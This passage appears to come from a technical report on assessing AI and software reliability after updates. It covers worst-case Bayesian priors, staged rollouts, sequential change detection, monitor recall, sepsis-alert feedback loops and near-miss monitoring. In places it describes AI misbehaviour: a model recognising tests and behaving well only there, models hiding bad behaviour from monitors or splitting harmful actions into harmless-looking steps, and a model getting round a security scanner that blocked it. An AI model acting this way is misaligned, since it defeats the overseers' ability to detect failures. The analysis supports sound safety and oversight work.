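Now the system handles 50 demands without a failure. Using Bayes' rule, the assessor multiplies the probability of each possible pfd by the chance that a system with that pfd would have survived all 50, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A system that always fails could not have survived the run, so the original prior is no longer the least favourable, and the assessor has to find the one that is. The worst place for the 1% is now a pfd of about 1 in 50, which is high enough to be dangerous but low enough to give the system a fair chance of surviving 50 demands. The chance of failure on the next demand falls to about 1 in 1,750.

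This method will never give a figure below 1 in 2,000, however long the system runs without failing. The assessor stated no belief about better values, so the worst case keeps the whole 99% probability at exactly 1 in 2,000. To get a lower figure, the assessor must justify a further belief, such as some chance that the software has no faults. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could argue this for very simple software with evidence of formal verification, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so for a large language model.

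Doubt matters most when the original claim is very ambitious. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider a system whose assessors are 99% confident that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no worse than 1 in a billion, but whose pfd could be as bad as 1 in 1,000 if they are wrong. The chance of failure on the first demand could then be about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Claiming 1 in a trillion with the same 99% confidence would hardly change the result.

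### A 1% doubt about an update

The same reasoning gives a quick estimate for updates. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that an update has not added any failures of some serious kind. There is a 1% chance that it has added a failure probability x on each demand, and nobody knows how large x is. After n demands without a failure, the extra risk on the next one is roughly

0.01 × x × e^(−nx).

Here e^(−nx) is the chance that a system with the new fault would have handled n demands without failing. It approximates (1 − x)ⁿ very closely when x is small. The exact formula also divides by the overall probability of a clean run, which is between 0.99 and 1 if the old version's failures are too rare to affect it.

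This is how the risk depends on x after 3,700 clean demands:

| Failure probability added by the update | Chance of surviving 3,700 demands | Extra risk on the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically none | practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.25 in a million |
| 1 in 3,700 | 37% | 0.99 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 0.69 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96% | 0.10 in a million |

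A large fault would almost certainly have shown up within n clean demands, and a tiny one adds little risk. The extra risk is highest when x = 1/n, where it is 0.01/(e × n), with e about 2.718. So about 3,700 clean demands are enough to bring the extra risk below 1 in a million, whatever x is.

The zero-failure bound requires 3 million demands without a failure to show a pfd below 1 in a million at 95% confidence. The developer in this example needs far fewer because most of the assurance comes from being 99% sure beforehand. With 10% doubt instead of 1%, the same result would take roughly ten times as many demands. The demands must also be representative of later use, and someone has to notice every failure. If reviewers notice only one failure in ten, the developer needs about 37,000 demands with no noticed failures.

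The figure of 1 in a million also averages two very different situations. The chance that the update added no fault is more than 99%. But in the worst row of the table, there is still about a 0.4% chance that it added a fault that causes a failure once in 3,700 demands. Such a fault would cause about 270 extra failures a day in a service with a million daily demands. For a service of that size, the chance of at least one extra failure over the next day could still be almost 1%, so the 3,700 demands would have done very little to reduce it.

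### Claiming that the new version is no worse

So far the old version's failure rate has hardly mattered. In practice an assessor is usually unsure of that as well. Write A for the pfd of the old version and B for the pfd of the new one. Littlewood and colleagues express the belief that the new version is no worse as

P(B ≤ A) = φ,

where φ (phi) is the assessor's confidence in it. In one set of examples, the assessor is 99% confident that the old version's pfd was at most 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. The table shows the worst-case chance that the new version fails on its next demand.

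| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Before any use | After 10 clean demands | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1% | 0.51% | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.101% | 0.100% |

A short trial of the new version helps a lot because it rules out the disastrous cases. But the result never falls below 0.1%, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one. The two might be equally good, and the old one might only just have met the 0.1% figure.

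Littlewood and colleagues prove that using beliefs about the old version's pfd as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. In one of their examples, the assessor expects the old version to fail about once in 1,000 demands. After 100,000 demands on the new version without a failure, the reused prior gives a pfd of about 9 in a million, while the worst case is 26 in a million. Reusing the prior leaves out the possibility that the old version was bad and the new one is only mediocre. A mediocre system can survive many more demands than a bad one, so it takes more failure-free demands to rule out.

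The exact wording of the claim also affects the result. Salako and colleagues compare several formal versions:

| Formal claim | In words |
|---|---|
| P(B ≤ A) = φ | The new version is probably no worse. |
| P(B ≤ A and A ≤ α) = φ | The old version's pfd was probably at most α, and the new version is no worse. |
| P(B ≤ A) = φ within each of three ranges of A | The new version is probably no worse, whether the old one was good, middling or bad. |

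They apply these claims to a self-driving car that has driven in one city and is about to start in another. The mathematics is the same for a car that stays where it is and gets new software. For each city, the assessor is 90% confident that the car has at most one fatal accident in 10 billion miles. The aim is to be 95% confident of at most one in 100 million miles in the new city. Without any record from the old city, this takes 75.5 million miles there without a fatal accident. With the simplest version of the claim, P(B ≤ A) = φ, their formulas give these distances:

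| Fatality-free miles in the old city | Miles needed in the new city, φ = 95% | Miles needed in the new city, φ = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | 81 million | 87 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million | 88 million |
| 460 million | 17 million | 92 million |
| 7.55 billion | 88 million | 164 million |

With φ at 95% and 460 million miles from the old city, the car needs less than a quarter of the 75.5 million miles it would otherwise have to drive. With φ at 80%, or anywhere else between 10% and 90%, the claim adds nothing in this example, because the assessor is already 90% confident about each city separately. In that range, the assessor would do better to leave the old city out and have the car drive the 75.5 million miles.

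The last row looks absurd because billions of clean miles in the old city make the task harder. This happens because the stated claims allow an odd belief that, if the car was superb in the old city, it narrowly misses the target in the new one. More clean miles in the old city make it more likely that the car was superb there, so the belief has a greater effect on the result. Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject this belief, but the assessor then has to find evidence for a further claim that excludes it. Salako and colleagues warn against simply choosing whichever formal version gives the best result.

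### Releasing a system in stages

Instead of estimating the pfd, a developer can ask how much more use is safe to allow. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, answer this for fleets of self-driving vehicles. They begin with the probability that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. If there is such a fault, they assume the worst about how often it causes accidents. They then calculate how far the fleet can drive, as a multiple of its accident-free use so far, while keeping a 95% chance of no accident.

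| Future use, as a multiple of past use | Initial confidence needed that there is no such fault |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

To be 95% confident that a system will have no accidents over a hundred times its past use, an assessor must have been almost that confident before seeing its accident-free record. The record helps more when the period ahead is shorter. An assessor who starts out only 82% confident can be 95% confident that the system will have no accidents over as much use again as it has already had.

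Take the case where initial confidence is 92% and future use can be five times past use. A fleet of fixed size that has run for two months without an accident can run for another ten. A growing fleet uses up its allowance sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. After t years, the fleet can therefore run for a further h years, where

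(t + h)² = 6t², so h = (√6 − 1) × t ≈ 1.45t.

One clean year then covers about 17 more months. Sudden growth shortens that period further. In one example, five vehicles run for two years, after which ten new ones start work every month, and the period covered drops to about ten months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the period stays above 15 months.

An AI company can expand use much faster than a car factory can. Suppose it gives a new model to 1% of its users for one day and sees no serious failure. With the same fivefold allowance, it can continue for five more days at 1%, but for only 72 minutes if it releases the model to everyone. A gradual release works better, with each step five times as large as all the use before it. Starting from 1,000 demands without a serious failure, six steps are enough to pass 30 million demands, a month's use for a service that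 handles a million a day. The risk of a serious failure is at most about 5% in each step, and over all the steps together it cannot exceed the developer's initial doubt of 8%.

A staged rollout works only if the company knows that one step caused no problems before it starts the next. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users had reached every user before the company noticed the problem. The early users must also resemble the later ones, so a random 1% of users is better than a group of volunteers.

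A single accident invalidates the argument, because it shows that the fault exists. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini also consider systems too complex to be free of faults, for which an assessor might believe only that the pfd is extremely small. The same calculation then works as long as a failure at that rate is unlikely over the period. A chatbot makes ordinary mistakes every day, so a developer could use the argument only for rare and serious failures. Even then, if the lowest pfd the developer can claim is 1 in 10 million, three failures would be expected in 30 million demands, and the argument would no longer hold well before the month was over.

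The calculation also assumes that the pfd stays the same from past to future use. Bishop and his co-authors think this may be true for trucks in a mine, but that for consumer cars under rapid development it may be true only in the short periods between upgrades. After an upgrade, the developer has to start again with a small number of users or show that the new version is no worse than the old one.

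### What could justify the claim for an AI model

Salako and colleagues suggest taking φ from the history of similar changes, and the kind of change matters a lot. One of their best cases is adding a safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system. If the monitor can only prevent failures, the new system fails only on demands where the old one also failed, so its pfd cannot be higher. A filter that can only block a chatbot's answers comes close to this if the underlying model and the requests stay the same. The argument works for dangerous answers but not for wrong refusals, which the filter will probably make more common.

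The case for relying on old evidence is weaker after a bug fix, because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. It is weaker still after retraining, which can alter all of a model's weights, so there is no group of requests on which the new model is guaranteed to behave as the old one did. In their paper on staged release, Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may make the probability of failure on demand rise and fall without clearly improving.

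A developer could still rely on its record of past updates. If none of n earlier updates made a certain kind of failure more common, the probability that the next one won't either is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the same formula as for a development method that has succeeded in all n of its projects. To be 99% sure, the developer would need 98 such updates, or more than eight years of monthly releases. If 2 of the last 20 updates had made the failure more common, it could be only about 86% sure, or (18 + 1)/(20 + 2). In the self-driving example, that would be too low for the claim to add anything.

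The real record includes harmful updates, such as those to GPT-4o in April 2025 and Claude Code the following spring, and it probably omits others. People noticed the flattery and the forgetfulness because they were common, but an update that doubled a failure rate of one in ten million could easily have seemed harmless. A developer therefore needs a separate φ for each kind of failure, and has the least evidence for the rarest kinds. The developer could be almost certain that a new model makes fewer mistakes overall without knowing whether it is more likely to help someone make a poison.

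Old evidence may not apply even to unchanged software if its surroundings are different. The Ariane 5 rocket reused Ariane 4's inertial platform, the unit that tracks a rocket's motion. Littlewood and colleagues cite this as a case where people wrongly believed that the new environment was no more demanding than the old. The first version of the control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Similarly, an AI agent with a good record may be less reliable once it gets new tools.

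### Attempts with language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies reliability methods of this kind to language models. It divides a model's work into domains such as law and coding, and each domain into narrower ones, such as programming in Python and in C++. Results in Python then affect the estimate for C++, and vice versa. The paper weights the estimates by an operational profile and calculates the probability that the model will complete a given number of future tasks without a failure.

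They also use a set of priors instead of one. Suppose several experts' estimates of how often a model fails range from 20% to 80%, and each expert holds their view as strongly as if it came from ten trials. If the model then fails in 3 of 10 real trials, the updated estimates range from 25% to 55%. After 300 failures in 1,000 trials, they range only from 29.9% to 30.5%. A wide range shows the assessor that the answer still depends mostly on opinion.

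An assessor could include an earlier model's record in such priors, but would need the same evidence that the new model is no worse and would have to avoid the optimistic shortcut that Littlewood and colleagues found. The method also assumes that each task runs in a session with no memory of earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that long conversations and agents that use tools need fundamentally different reliability models.

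*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) takes a simpler approach, applying the coin model to each answer. It estimates the chance of failure from repeated tests and projects how many failures to expect in sustained use. This projection has the coin model's usual limits. In work on the general theory, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future. This is closer to what a developer needs to know before a release than a bound on the pfd.

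### Clean tests that reduce confidence

All these calculations become unreliable if a model behaves differently when someone is testing it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study a more general form of the problem. In their analysis, an assessor can allow a small probability, 5% in one example, that test results are linked, so that one success makes the next more likely. This could happen because the tests are too easy or because the testers miss failures. In the extreme case, every result matches the first. A system with a probability of failure on demand slightly worse than 1 in 10,000 would then have a nearly 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

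In their examples, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first as tests without failures accumulate, then falls towards zero. Even a good system would eventually fail if the tests were independent, so after an extremely long run without a failure, the more plausible explanation is that the tests cannot reveal failures.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an updated model recognises tests and behaves perfectly in them, but fails once in 1,000 demands in real use. This possibility adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of failure on the next real demand, and no number of clean tests will reduce that added risk. After 3,700 clean demands in real use, it would fall to about 1 in 4 million, as long as someone would have noticed a failure.

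## What monitoring can and cannot detect in time

A period without reported failures after an update is evidence of reliability only if someone would have noticed a failure. Outdated reliability estimates would matter much less if developers could notice every change quickly. They could release an update, watch it closely and withdraw it as soon as failures became more common. Whether this works depends on how many failures happen before anyone can tell that the rate has changed.

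### How an alarm builds up evidence

Statisticians call this problem *sequential change detection*. A monitor checks each demand and keeps a running score that compares two possibilities, for example that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is still 1 in a million or has doubled to 2 in a million. A failure is twice as likely if the rate has doubled, so each failure adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score. A success is slightly less likely, so each success subtracts about a millionth.

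While the failure rate stays at one per million demands, the score falls by about 0.31 on average over each million demands. If the rate doubles, the score instead rises by about 0.39 on average. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. At a score of ln 20, or about 3.0, the record is 20 times as likely under the doubled rate as under the old one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests as betting. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets at fair odds that something has changed. If nothing has, the gambler's expected wealth stays at one dollar, so the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. The score is the logarithm of the gambler's wealth, so a threshold of ln 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

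Suppose an update doubles the failure rate and the monitor starts on release day. The *detection delay*, the time or number of demands between the change and the alarm, is on average about

ln 20 / (0.000002 × ln 2 − 0.000001) ≈ 7.8 million demands.

At 2 failures per million, about 16 failures happen before the alarm, and about half of them would have happened without the update. The true averages are slightly higher because the last failure usually takes the score a little past the threshold.

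### Sixteen failures at any base rate

If the failure rate rises from p to r times p, the average number of failures before the alarm is about

r × ln 20 / (r × ln r − r + 1).

The base rate p has cancelled out. A lower rate makes the wait longer, but the number of failures during it stays the same.

| Change in failure rate | Demands before the alarm | Failures before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 7,700 | 16 |
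| From 1 to 2 in a million | 7.8 million | 16 |
| From 1 to 2 in a billion | 7.8 billion | 16 |
| From 1 to 1.5 in a million | 28 million | 42 |
| From 1 to 1.1 in a million | 620 million | 680 |

Monitoring suits failures that are frequent and individually tolerable, such as wrong dates or failed programming tasks. Sixteen of those are acceptable if they reveal that an update has made a chatbot worse. Monitoring cannot by itself support a claim about failures where even one is too many, such as helping someone make a poison. If the rate of such failures rose a hundredfold, the first one would usually set off the alarm, but a monitor that counts failures cannot raise an alarm before one has happened.

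Stricter limits on false alarms delay detection. Lowering the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 1% raises the threshold to ln 100, and the alarm for a doubled failure rate then comes after about 12 million demands and 24 failures.

A service with a million demands a day would take about eight days to detect a doubling of its failure rate from 1 to 2 in a million. One with 100,000 demands a day would take 78 days, so if it released a new version every month, it would usually replace the faulty version before detecting the increase. During a staged rollout to 1% of users, the new version of the larger service would handle only 10,000 demands a day, and detecting the doubling would take more than two years. The early stages of a rollout can still reveal a very bad update, since one that raised the failure rate to 1 in 1,000 would cause about ten failures on the first day.

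After monitoring detects a problem, developers still have to find the cause and fix it. Anthropic's engineers took over a week to find the cause of the caching bug in Claude Code. Failures continue during such a search unless the developer can go back to an older version.

### Checking all the time

Most people who monitor a system don't know when a change will happen. The score in the example falls steadily while nothing is wrong, so after 30 million demands without a change it would be about −9. A doubling at that point would take about 32 million more demands to detect. Engineers avoid this by resetting the score to zero whenever it becomes negative, a method called CUSUM. The average detection delay is then at most about 6 million demands.

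Resetting gives up the 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, because each reset starts a new bet. In this example, false alarms would come about once every 68 million demands, or every ten weeks at a million demands a day. Staff could reasonably investigate that many, but a service with 100 such monitors for different kinds of failure would have more than one false alarm a day.

Ordinary statistical tests are poorly suited to continuous checking because they control false alarms only for a single look at the data. A 5% test applied to fresh data every day has a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a month. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a method that controls false alarms however often people look and whenever they decide to stop.

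One monitoring method first tests the model on examples with known answers and calculates an upper limit on its normal error rate. As the correct answers for new cases become known, it calculates a lower limit on the error rate in use. This lower limit is designed to hold at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability. The method raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a set tolerance, so harmless changes in the inputs should not trigger it.

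They tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of several distortions, including blurring and zigzag lines, only shifting the digits consistently caused harm, although it looked the mildest to a person. In another test on photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. A monitor that responded to every visible change would have raised many unnecessary alarms.

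The guarantee needs few assumptions. Losses must have a known maximum, the observations must be independent, and someone must eventually learn the correct answers for at least some of them. The error rate may drift over time, but the method then tests the average since monitoring began, which reacts slowly after a long period of good performance. If a system fails on 1% of its first 100,000 demands and on 3% of those that follow, the average takes another 100,000 demands to reach 2%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests a running average, so its method reacts slowly too.

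The guarantee also changes if nobody knows when the shift might begin. For this case, Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a result for restarted tests. It ensures only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the permitted chance of a false alarm in one test. With δ at 5%, the guaranteed minimum average is 20 steps. The CUSUM example did far better because it assumed a particular distribution of failures.

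A small test set cannot reliably measure the rate of rare failures. With 1,000 labelled examples, the upper limit on the error rate in one simulation was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. This margin is acceptable for a classifier that makes mistakes every day, but it is 25,000 times as large as a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in a million.

Prinster and colleagues' method measures how unusual each new outcome is compared with earlier ones, for example by how far a prediction missed. If nothing has changed, the new outcome is equally likely to have any rank among the old ones, and the method checks for departures from this pattern. The older version of this test raises an alarm even when the inputs change harmlessly. The new version gives more weight to past cases that resemble current inputs, so it can adapt to a mild shift. A second test uses only the inputs.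 If both tests detect a change, the system is probably receiving unfamiliar inputs, while an alarm from the main test alone suggests that similar inputs now lead to different outcomes.

The researchers made harmful changes to three real datasets and counted the observations before each alarm. The first two columns show results for monitors with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last two are for monitors allowed one false alarm every 20,000 observations on average.

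| Dataset | Strangeness test, 1% limit | Error-tracking test, 1% limit | Strangeness test, one per 20,000 | Error-tracking test, one per 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The error-tracking tests come from Podkopaev and Ramdas. The strangeness test was more than three times as fast as these tests under the strict limit, but under the looser one it was barely faster on two of the datasets. One likely reason is that it uses the size of every error, while the error-tracking tests count only whether the true value fell outside a predicted range.

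Early versions of the paper left out a condition that the proof needs, which is that each new observation may depend on which earlier ones occurred but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added the condition after finding a counterexample to their original theorem, and they say that their experiments are unaffected. Successive messages in a conversation are unlikely to meet this condition, because each message responds to the answer just before it.

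Smaller changes take longer to detect, whichever test is used. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected detection delay gets longer as the increase in loss gets smaller.

### Failures that nobody counts

The figure of 16 failures applies only if the monitor detects every failure. *Monitor recall* is the share of real failures that the monitor detects. With a recall of 50%, the detected rate in the example rises from 0.5 to 1 in a million. The alarm still requires about 16 detected failures, so it comes after 15.5 million demands and about 31 real failures. With a recall of 10%, it comes after about 155 real failures.

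Monitoring can miss most failures without anyone realising. Bus drivers in Austin reported none of the Waymo violations that cameras on their buses had recorded. Thumbs-down ratings would have missed much of GPT-4o's flattery, since many users liked it.

False positives cause a different delay. Suppose a monitor detects every failure but also wrongly flags one ordinary demand in 100,000. When real failures double from 1 to 2 in a million, flags rise only from 11 to 12 in a million. An alarm based on the flags alone would take about 68 million demands to detect the change, and about 136 real failures would happen in that time. But at a million demands a day, a person would have to read only 11 or 12 flagged cases a day to pick out the real failures, which would bring the delay back to what it was without false positives.

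Measuring recall is harder, because someone has to find failures that the monitor missed. With a failure rate of 1 in a million and a recall of 50%, a reviewer would have to read about two million unflagged demands to find one missed failure. Developers can plant known failures instead, but those may be easier to detect than real ones.

Comparing the results of two different monitors can help estimate how many failures each one misses. If the first finds 40 failures, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the first has found 20 of the second's 30. Its recall is therefore about two-thirds, and the total number of failures is about 60. This estimate is reliable only if the monitors miss failures independently. Littlewood and Strigini's point about backup programs applies here too, because both monitors may miss the cases that are hard to recognise. The estimate of recall will then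 be too high.

If a monitor's recall stays constant, a rise in the failure rate takes longer to trigger an alarm, but if recall falls, the alarm may never come. For example, if an update doubles the failure rate and halves the recall, the monitor detects as many failures as before. An update could easily do both. Recall could fall because the new model writes down less of its reasoning, or spreads a harmful action over more steps that each look acceptable. An estimate of monitor recall therefore applies to a particular version of a system, just as a pfd does, and developers need to measure it again after an update.

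Some models may also behave differently when they detect monitoring. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, list this among the barriers to security monitoring. They also cite a prediction that developers of AI agents may have to accept slower, more expensive or slightly less capable models to keep them easy to monitor. Competition will make it hard for developers to accept that trade-off, especially when a model's failures are so rare that nobody has seen one.

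### Sepsis alerts that prevent what they predict

A monitor that records every outcome correctly can still produce a wrong reliability estimate if the system affects those outcomes. Hospitals face this problem when they use software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. American hospitals admit an estimated 1.7 million adults with sepsis a year, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and early treatment saves lives.

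Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how a useful alert can make the model that issued it look inaccurate. The model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will fall dangerously within six hours. Staff give fluids and drugs, and the blood pressure stays up. When someone later compares predictions with outcomes, the alert looks like a false alarm.

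Their paper explains the effect without simulating it, but an invented example shows how large it can be. A model flags 1,000 patients, each with a true 30% risk of septic shock if nobody intervenes. Another 100 patients develop shock without an alert. Treatment after an alert prevents two-thirds of the cases among flagged patients.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff treat every flagged patient |
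|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop shock | 300 | 100 |
| Unflagged patients who develop shock | 100 | 100 |
| Alerts that look correct | 30% | 10% |
| Cases of shock with an earlier alert | 75% | 50% |

The model gives the same scores in both columns, but both measures of accuracy get worse because the alerts prevent 200 cases of shock. Better treatment would worsen both measures further.

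A monitor that tracked accuracy would raise an alarm, and a hospital might respond by retraining the model on the new outcomes. The retrained model would estimate these patients' risk at only 10%. If it then stopped flagging them, staff would no longer treat them early, and the 200 cases would return.

Monitoring can also miss harm that a model's predictions help cause. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies an artificial lung to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for one group, so its members don't get the machine, and more of them die. A model retrained on these deaths predicts 0% for the group. The predictions look accurate, so a monitor that compares them with outcomes would raise no alarm.

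Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released the best-known sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that one external validation found that the model detected only 33% of cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUC, the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across several validations.

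Some changes in the model's behaviour were easy to see. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. Over six weeks, the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Alerts per day rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Counting alerts would reveal such a change within days, but it could not show how many of the extra alerts were wrong, because many patients with COVID-19 were seriously ill.

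Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. To detect 60% of cases, Michigan would have had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and Emory at 37, so a threshold tested in one hospital could perform badly in another. Staff would also have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

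These results may be too favourable. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patient showed signs of organ damage. An alert could prompt those orders, which would make it more likely to be counted as correct. The first version ran silently during the study while the second sent the alerts, so this effect would favour the second. However, if an alert helped staff prevent sepsis, it would be counted as a false alarm, which would make the second version look worse.

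Wong and colleagues think the bias was small because the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, and all four systems had already used alerts from the old one. This suggests that labelling did not change suddenly, but the old alerts could already have affected which patients received the label. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for care.

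Some evidence suggests that acting on alerts can change outcomes. In a study of TREWS, another sepsis system, the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not address it, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the gap.

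A randomised trial gives the clearest evidence of whether a model helps patients. Researchers compare patient outcomes in hospitals or wards that use the model with outcomes in those that do not, instead of relying on how accurate its predictions look. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take years, during which patients and treatments change. They also suggest using models that predict what would happen under a particular treatment, though these need detailed data and strong assumptions. A cheaper first step is to record whether staff acted on each alert. If accuracy falls mainly where they did, the reason may be that staff prevented the outcomes the model predicted.

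Chatbot developers can have trouble telling whether their filters prevent harm. When a filter blocks a request, nobody finds out what the user would have done with the answer. A fall in reported harm could mean that the filter works or that fewer people are trying to cause harm.

### What practitioners told NIST

Many people who monitor AI systems lack the kind of outcome record that eventually shows hospitals whether most patients recovered. Rao and colleagues collected these practitioners' complaints for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published them in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

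The team held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted participants' statements by theme. The document reports a total attendance of over 250, although its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. It divides monitoring into six categories.

| Category | Question | A difficulty raised at the workshops or in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Drift is hard to detect, and correct answers are often missing |
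| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people and of high quality? | Few studies cover feedback between people and AI |
| Security | Is it safe from attacks and misuse? | A model may hide bad behaviour from monitors |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Many organisations don't track breaches of their terms of use |
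| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | Incident reports can miss harm spread over thousands of people |

The lack of correct answers, or labels, is the most serious of these difficulties for the tests described above. According to papers in the review, labels are often late, expensive or unavailable. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Without labels, a developer can see that requests have changed but cannot tell whether failures have become more common.

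Participants also thought that developers paid too little attention to feedback between users and AI systems. One asked how to document changes in people's behaviour as they use a system. Such a record would help distinguish a change in the operational profile from a change in the model, a distinction Claude Code users could not make from their own logs.

Monitoring can fall behind as AI systems change. Participants said suppliers were adding features faster than customers could work out how to monitor them, and one paper in the review warned that today's standards would probably be inadequate within a year. Human reviewers may not keep up as use grows. Organisations can use another language model to do the reviewing, but they then have to check how many failures that model misses, and check again whenever it changes.

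*New Report*, NIST's summary of the document by Rao and colleagues, describes monitoring in the AI sector as "a vast and fragmented space". This description is based on practitioners' statements and published papers. Rao and colleagues did not test any monitors, so their work shows which problems people in the field worry about but gives no recall or detection delay for any actual system.

### Near-misses as an earlier signal

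Less serious events can warn a developer of serious failures before they happen. A *near-miss* is an event that could have led to a failure but did not, such as a harmful answer that a filter blocked or a car illegally passing a school bus when no child was crossing.

Near-misses are useful for monitoring because they are more common than serious failures. Suppose a system has 100 near-misses for every serious failure, and an update doubles both, raising serious failures from 1 to 2 in a million demands. A monitor must count about 16 events to detect the change, whether it counts near-misses or serious failures. That takes 78,000 demands with near-misses and 7.8 million with serious failures. The expected number of serious failures in 78,000 demands is 0.16, so there is about an 86% chance that the near-miss alarm sounds before any serious failure.

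Counting near-misses can warn of serious failures only if the two rise together. The rate of serious failures is the rate of dangerous events multiplied by the chance that nothing stops them. If an update makes a chatbot attempt harmful answers twice as often, the number of blocked answers will rise. If the update instead weakens the filter, more harmful answers will get through, while the number of blocked answers may fall. A developer who tracked only blocked answers could mistake that fall for an improvement.

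Waymo's school-bus fault shows that near-misses are useful but limited as warnings. Crash statistics did not reveal the fault because nobody reported a collision, but records of illegal passes led engineers to the cause. Still, eight weeks went by between the first case that Waymo's monitoring recorded and the last software repair, and it was lucky that none of the passes during that time injured a child.

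A near-miss can also come too late to serve as a warning. When a security scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model, the model found a way around it within the same task. Monthly totals of blocked actions would have come too late to prevent this. The system would have had to stop the task at the first blocked attempt, or a person would have had to step in.

People can also change the number of recorded near-misses without changing the risk of failure. Publicity may lead users to report more incidents, which looks like a rise in near-misses. Training a model to avoid a warning sign may remove the sign but leave the failure, as happened when Williams and colleagues filtered the booking model's training data. Developers should therefore keep some near-miss measures out of training and periodically check that they still rise and fall with real failures. This check won't work for the rarest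 failures, because there will be too few cases.

A chatbot can come close to giving a harmful answer without any user seeing it. Before and after an update, a developer could calculate what Jones and colleagues call elicitation probabilities, the chances that requests will produce a specific harmful answer. The developer could do this for a fixed set of requests and a fresh sample from real use. If the chance for the riskiest request rose from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 8,100, the developer would know before anyone had received the answer. The comparison covers only harmful answers that someone has thought to specify, and a new way of asking could still produce one of these answers without appearing in either set of requests.

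## Safety cases and rules that require re-assessment after a change

If new measurements show that a model has become riskier, the developer has to decide whether the model's earlier approval still stands. This is easier if someone recorded which results the approval depended on. Engineers record this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack", and divides it into smaller claims until each can be supported directly by evidence such as a test result.

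In traditional engineering, a safety case mostly stays the same until the next design change or certification. Lee, Zhu and colleagues argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that AI systems change too often for this.

### Claims linked to measurements

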